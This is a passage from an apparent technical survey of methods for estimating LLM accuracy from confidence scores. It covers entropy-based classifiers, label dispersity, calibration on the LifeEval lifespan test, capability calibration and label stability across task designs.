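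In the combination where the researchers tested it, increasing the number of unlabelled items from 200 to 1,000 cut the estimate's average error from 3.9 points to 2.6. Recording more positions in the sorted list made little difference, so the fine detail of the histogram seems to add little. When the researchers used the predicted accuracy to choose between prompts, they achieved only about 16% of the improvement that the best prompt would have brought.

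#### A successor on newer models

In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) estimated the accuracy of nine newer open models, with 3 to 20 billion parameters, on ten sets of mathematics and science questions. At each token of a reply, they computed the entropy of the 20 most probable tokens. A classifier used summaries of these entropies, such as the mean, the maximum and several percentiles, to predict whether the reply was correct. They averaged its predictions over each data set to estimate the model's accuracy.

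When only the easiest and hardest sets were used for training, the average error in estimated accuracy on the other eight ranged from 3 percentage points for Phi-3.5-mini to 15 for gpt-oss-20b. For eight of the nine models, estimated and true accuracy had a correlation of at least 0.90. Training on two sets of medium difficulty instead raised the errors to between 9 and 19 points, and training on a single set gave median errors of 20 to 27 points.

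The threshold method did much better here than in the 2023 study. Across all choices of training data, its best version had a median error of 8 points, compared with 13 for the classifier. That version used the highest entropy in each reply as its score, while other scores led to errors of up to 20 points. The method may therefore have done poorly in 2023 partly because of the scores it used.

How well the predictions separated right replies from wrong ones had almost nothing to do with how closely their average matched the model's accuracy. Differences in AUROC explained less than 10% of the variation in the accuracy estimate's error, and some estimates were accurate even with an AUROC close to 0.5. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro suggest that the predictions are noisy but calibrated, so the noise cancels in the average. Like the hypothetical classifier C, these models can produce scores that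 are good evidence of overall accuracy but poor evidence of which answers are wrong.

A one-word label gives the method less data, because the reply may be a single token with a single entropy. The method also needs token probabilities. On ordinary chat conversations, where another LLM graded the replies, the estimates followed the grades closely for only four of the nine models.

#### The mix of predicted labels

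If a classifier labels all of 1,000 varied reviews "positive", something is probably wrong, even if its confidence is 0.99 each time. Deng and colleagues therefore combine confidence with "dispersity", their term for the variety of the predicted labels, not the spread of the scores. On image classifiers, measures that combined the two generally tracked accuracy better than either alone.

Their preferred measure, the nuclear norm, is calculated from a table of label probabilities with a row for each item and a column for each label. It is the sum of the table's singular values, which measure its size along independent directions, scaled to a maximum of 1. With two labels, a classifier gets 1 if it is certain of every label and uses both equally often, 0.71 if it is certain of the same label every time, and 0.50 if it always gives both labels a probability of 0.5.

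This measure works badly when one class is rare. If 2% of posts are harmful, a perfect moderation classifier scores 0.80, while one that assigns the two labels by coin toss, with complete certainty, scores 1. Deng and colleagues report that the measure tolerates moderate imbalance but acknowledge problems when the imbalance is severe. An analyst who knows roughly how common each label should be can use a simpler check and compare those rates with how often the model gave each label.

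### Do the scores fall when the task is harder?

Yang and colleagues proposed a measure for this as part of their comparison of 17 prompts. If scores have the same distribution on every data set, easy or hard, they carry little meaning. Yang and colleagues therefore measure how far the scores on one data set differ from those on all the data sets together, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum of p × log(p ÷ q) over all score values

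Here p is the share of the data set's items with a given score, and q is the same share across all the data sets. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.95 to 80% of the items in an easy set and to 40% of those in an equally large hard set, and gives 0.70 to the rest. Across both sets, 60% of the scores are 0.95. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.09 for the easy set and 0.08 for the hard one.

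The measure doesn't depend on the direction of the change or on how far the scores move. If the model gave the higher scores to the hard set, the two values would swap places. If every easy item scored 0.95 and every hard one 0.94, with a separate bar for each value, both divergences would be 0.69, the maximum for two sets of equal size. A plot of mean confidence against accuracy, with one point for each data set, is easier to interpret. The points should lie on a line with a slope of 1, and a slope near 0 means that the scores don't vary with difficulty.

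Such a plot would have been nearly flat for the models of 2024. Average accuracy on the ten data sets ranged from 0.5 to 0.9, but average confidence stayed high for small and large models alike. An operator who used average confidence to estimate accuracy would have been roughly right on the easiest sets but far too optimistic on the hardest. Large models were better calibrated than small ones mostly because they were more accurate, not because they gave lower confidence scores.

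*Descriptive versus Regulatory Uncertainty in Bounded Predictive Systems* (2026) reports a similar result for token probabilities. Llama 3.1 70B solved 100% of the tasks that needed only established results, 67% of those that needed a new derivation and 17% of those unlike anything familiar. Its average token entropy barely changed, at 0.09, 0.10 and 0.10 nats respectively. The accuracies are all multiples of a sixth, so there may have been very few tasks of each kind. Entropy averaged over a whole reply also reflects the choice of wording, which may hide a change at the tokens that determine the answer.

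#### Guessing a lifespan

Differences between data sets in topic and format make such comparisons hard to interpret. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a test called LifeEval, in which every question has the same form. The model is given a person's sex and an age the person has reached, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the actual probability for any guess, so the researchers could compare each score with a known chance of success instead of a single right or wrong outcome.

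Averaged over eleven models, confidence was 34.2% for guesses that had to be within one year, while the actual probability of being right was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. Confidence rose by 46 percentage points between the two margins, while the actual probability rose by 82. The models were overconfident on the hard questions and underconfident on the easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect when they see it in people.

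The average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Actual chance | Mean confidence | ECE | Scores that are multiples of 5% | Hard-easy slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 | 18% | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 | 29% | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.063 | 99% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 | 100% | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 | 99.5% | 0.87 |
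| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 100% | 1.00 |

The last column shows how much overconfidence grows as the questions get harder. Because these models made nearly the best possible guesses, a value of 0 means that confidence follows difficulty fully, and 1 means that it doesn't respond to difficulty at all. By this measure, Claude Haiku 3 was about as confident on the hardest questions as on the easiest.

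The six models guessed almost equally well, but their mean confidence ranged from 50% to 80%. The most confident model was slightly less accurate than the others. Mean confidence is therefore a poor way to choose between models.

Claude Sonnet 4 gave confidence scores in multiples of 5% almost every time, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was lower than the 0.098 of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gave such multiples only half the time. Rounded scores can still track difficulty well if the model uses the whole scale.

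The correlation between confidence and the actual probability averaged 0.94 for the five models marketed as reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six. The reasoning models were also generally newer and larger, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the difference. None of the eleven is a current leading model, but the result shows that stated confidence can follow difficulty closely.

LifeEval is also a favourable case, because the margin given in each question shows how hard the question is. A classifier that misses the sarcasm in a review has no such cue. The hard-easy pattern returned on the study's other question sets, which have ordinary right and wrong answers. Michael and colleagues found overconfidence on logic puzzles from a law-school admission test, where accuracy averaged 58.6%, and underconfidence on science questions and a reading test that were easy for the models.

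### The chance of solving one item

LLMs often choose their tokens partly at random, so the same model can label the same review correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, argue that a confidence score can then have two targets. The usual target is whether one answer is correct, scored as 1 or 0. The other is the model's expected accuracy on the item, which is the share of correct answers it would give over endless attempts. They call agreement with this second target "capability calibration".

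Capability calibration is stricter than ordinary calibration. A score of 0.80 is capability-calibrated only if the model has an 80% chance of being right on each item with that score, whereas ordinary calibration requires only that it be right on 80% of those items overall.

The algebra that splits the Brier score by score level also links these two targets. If s is the score and m the expected accuracy, the expected squared error against one answer is:

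(s − m)² + m × (1 − m)

Averaging over all the items gives:

ordinary Brier score = capability Brier score + average of m × (1 − m)

The last term comes from randomness in the model's own answers. For an item with an expected accuracy of 0.7, it adds 0.21 to the ordinary error, whatever the confidence score.

If the model always gives the same answer, m is either 0 or 1, so the last term is zero and the two Brier scores are identical. Capability calibration therefore adds information only for a classifier whose labels vary from run to run.

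The split holds only if an item has the same score whatever the model answers. A score written after the answer can differ between right and wrong answers. If it separated them perfectly, its ordinary error would be 0, which a single score per item can't achieve when the model gets the item right only some of the time. A score written after the answer is therefore better for an operator who has to accept or reject one label. Expected accuracy is more useful for deciding whether to send an item to the model, or how often.

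#### Predicting repeated attempts

In mathematics and programming, a common measure of success is whether at least one of k attempts is right:

chance of at least one right answer = 1 − (1 − m)^k

If a model's expected accuracy is 0.3, its chance of at least one success is 0.30 in one attempt and 0.76 in four independent attempts. The outcome of a single attempt is a poor basis for predicting this, because an analyst who relied on it would predict either success or failure however many attempts the model gets.

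Yang, Wu and colleagues compared two ways of predicting a model's success on 500 mathematics problems. One used the known outcome of a single answer, and the other used a probe trained to estimate expected accuracy from the model's activations before it answered. For Qwen3-8B and 64 attempts, the mean squared error was 0.154 with the single outcome and 0.013 with the probe. For one attempt, the errors were close, at 0.054 and 0.047.

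They also used the scores to divide a fixed number of attempts among the problems. If m is the chance that one attempt at a problem succeeds, the next attempt after k failures adds m × (1 − m)^k to the chance of solving it, so the best plan is always to give the next attempt to the problem with the largest gain. With gpt-oss-20b, this plan solved more problems than an equal split, whether the scores came from the probe or from verbalised confidence.

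When a model labels the same item several times, the operator usually can't tell which label is right and has to take the most common one. With two possible labels, a majority vote of five answers is right 84% of the time if the expected accuracy is 0.7, but only 32% of the time if it is 0.4, which is worse than a single answer. With good estimates of expected accuracy, the operator could identify where repeated queries help and where a person should decide.

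#### How good are the estimates?

To measure expected accuracy, Yang, Wu and colleagues drew 100 answers to each question. They then asked the model how likely it was to answer correctly, without showing it an answer, and compared the result with the measured rate. These are the capability Brier scores on MMLU, where lower is better:

| Score | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
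| Random number from 0 to 1 | 0.257 | 0.287 | 0.302 |
| Verbalised | 0.156 | 0.126 | 0.080 |
| Verbalised, then recalibrated | 0.120 | 0.109 | 0.075 |
| Probe | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.088 |

The recalibration used questions with known answers to fit an increasing curve that maps scores to success rates. It made the most difference on SimpleQA, the set of hard factual questions, where it cut Qwen3-8B's error from 0.467 to 0.027. Before recalibration, the model's estimates were worse than random numbers, which had an error of 0.311.

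Random numbers are a weak baseline, though. A constant score equal to the model's average accuracy contains no information about individual questions, but its error is always at least 1/12 (0.083) lower than that of random numbers. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, random numbers had an error of 0.211 for Qwen3-8B, so the constant's error would be at most 0.128. The probe's error was 0.157, well below that of random numbers but above the constant's. On MMLU, all the real scores in the table had errors below the highest error the constant could have.

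### Stable labels and correct labels

Sampling agreement differs from expected accuracy, though the two are sometimes confused. If a model labels a review "positive" in nine of ten replies and the right label is "negative", its agreement is 0.9 and its expected accuracy is 0.1. With two labels, if m is the probability that a reply is correct, the chance that two replies agree is m² + (1 − m)², which is 0.82 whether m is 0.9 or 0.1. Agreement alone therefore can't show whether a model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong about an item.

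Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, measured stability and agreement with people on the same items. Seven LLMs, including GPT-5.4 and Llama 4, labelled 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech in twelve task designs. The designs varied in whether the model answered the two questions together or separately, read tweets one at a time or in batches of six, and gave a confidence score or only a label. Each model labelled every tweet three times in each design.

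Repeating the same design gave a median agreement of 0.91, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Changing the design lowered it to 0.76. Agreement with the majority label from human annotators was 0.54. Every model's labels matched each other across runs more closely than they matched the human labels.

The researchers then calculated the ECE of the stated confidence four times, each time with a different meaning of "correct":

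| The label agrees with | ECE, offensive language | ECE, hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| The same model in another design | 0.050 | 0.059 |
| The same model in another run | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| The majority of human annotators | 0.160 | 0.111 |
| One human annotator | 0.218 | 0.163 |

The confidence scores matched the model's own labels much better than human labels. Reiter and colleagues describe confidence as closest to the model's repeated outputs, but the errors were lowest when the design was changed. This is likely because repeated runs agreed more often than the scores implied, while changing the design lowered agreement to about the level of the scores.

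Part of the gap between the model and human rows comes from the task. Annotators disagree about what is offensive, and no score can predict one annotator's view when opinion is split. The majority label removes some of that noise, but the error against it is still two to three times the error against another design.

The study also tested whether labels changed between designs more often for tweets with lower mean confidence. For offensive language, confidence detected these changes with an AUROC of 0.93 for GPT-5.4 and 0.71 for GPT-4o-mini. Reiter and colleagues conclude that confidence doesn't measure stability across designs. That seems too strong for the better models, whose scores identified most of the unstable labels. Still, confidence can't replace a test with a second design, because it doesn't show which way the labels would change or by how much.

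The design also affected the confidence scores. When the same models read the same tweets in batches of six, their average confidence on offensive language fell by 6.6 percentage points. An analyst who used average confidence to estimate accuracy would get a different estimate for each design. Asking for a confidence score also raised the share of tweets marked offensive by 2.3 percentage points.

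The models marked about four in five of the tweets as offensive, so the tweets aren't typical of moderation. The study also doesn't report how well confidence ranked labels that matched the human majority above those that didn't, so the scores could be more or less useful for finding errors than the ECEs suggest.

Unstable labels set an upper limit on accuracy. If a model calls a tweet "offensive" in seven designs and "not offensive" in five, at most seven of the twelve labels can be right. Averaging the share of the most common label over all the tweets gives a ceiling on the model's average accuracy across the designs, without any human labels. The labels don't set a lower limit, because a model that marked every tweet "offensive" in every design would have a ceiling of 100%, whatever its true accuracy.
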